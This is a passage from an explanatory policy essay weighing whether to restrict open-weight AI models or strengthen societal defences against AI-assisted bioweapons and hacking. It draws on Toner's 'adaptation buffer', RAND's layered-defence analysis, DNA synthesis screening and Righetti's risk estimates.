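Researchers have measured the gap less thoroughly in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one evaluation, by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of the sensitive tasks in either field.

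In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. A ban on models that can help a novice make a known pathogen would therefore have to cover more and more people.

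She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore wants governments and companies to use the time to prepare. They could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, build the best AI into widely used security software, and help power and water companies improve their security. To lengthen the buffer, she supports short delays before developers release powerful open-weight models. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do would also lengthen it by letting people start preparing earlier.

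This plan suits hacking better than biology. A six-month buffer is long enough to fix many software flaws, but if a biological defence takes four years, it would arrive three and a half years too late. In Righetti's model, an AI that was good at coaching attackers, with no added safeguards, would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic by about 0.9 percentage points, or about three percentage points over those three and a half years. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short to prevent enormous damage, but still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

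Defenders may have more time in biology than the gap between open-weight and closed models suggests. In the Active Site trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing the laboratory work, so an open-weight model could match the best closed ones on tests long before it helped many people make a virus. Late preparation is also useful, because respirators that arrive too late for one generation of AI models will still protect people against attackers who use the next.

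### Stopping an attack early

AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and ban suspicious users. These safeguards should work best against beginners, who need the most help. They do little once a group can run an equally capable open-weight model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware have made monitoring for misuse impossible, so methods borrowed from nuclear arms control are no longer enough.

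DNA synthesis screening works at a later step, when companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for and who they are. Screening can stop an order regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any. It protects people much less if some suppliers don't take part. ScholarPeer reports RAND's warning that several of the defences it proposed would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

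The police can notice threats, suspicious purchases and people who talk about their plans, although they will get fewer tips if AI lets smaller groups do the same work. RAND suggests combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because each may see only activity that looks harmless by itself. Combining them could reveal more plots, but it would also give the authorities more information about innocent researchers.

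Safeguards, screening and policing can each fail without making the others useless. Suppose each independently stops half of all attempts, so that one in eight gets through. If an open-weight model removed the protection from safeguards, one in four would get through. The risk would double, but most attempts would still be blocked.

The RAND analysts also think the right mix of defences depends on the attacker. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it won't stop most state programmes, which governments have to deter instead. Deterrence works poorly on ideologically driven groups, but they are easier to disrupt.

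### Restrict the models or strengthen society?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether the user wants to sell something or steal a password. An email filter or web browser can detect signs of fraud that appear later, such as a link to a fake bank. A model that refused every request a criminal might make would be useless to many honest people.

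The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspection agency and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce the limits because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest AI models, but anyone can copy a finished open-weight model.

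Defences outside the model also work against people who don't use AI. In Righetti's estimate, trained biologists account for most of today's risk, and restricting chatbots would do little to stop them. Better disease detection would help against attacks by those biologists, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics, so it would be worth having even if fears about AI were exaggerated.

The best argument for restricting models is that a developer can add a filter or delay a release much sooner than a country can rebuild its defences against disease. On Righetti's headline figures, a highly capable AI coach without safeguards would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so keeping it out of attackers' hands for six months would prevent about 6,000. Releasing an open-weight model also can't be undone, whereas a company that has been too cautious can still release it later.

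*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. This is more convincing than choosing only one, because restrictions can protect people during the years it takes to build some defences, but restrictions that only delay harm achieve little if nobody uses that time to prepare.

Governments may already be relying mainly on adaptation to deal with hacking. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as a sign that the agencies accept nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from criminals.

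Restrictions also hinder defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, because programmers need AI that can find software flaws so they can fix them. In biology, far fewer people legitimately need detailed help with the most dangerous viruses. A developer could limit that help to approved researchers without most other users noticing.
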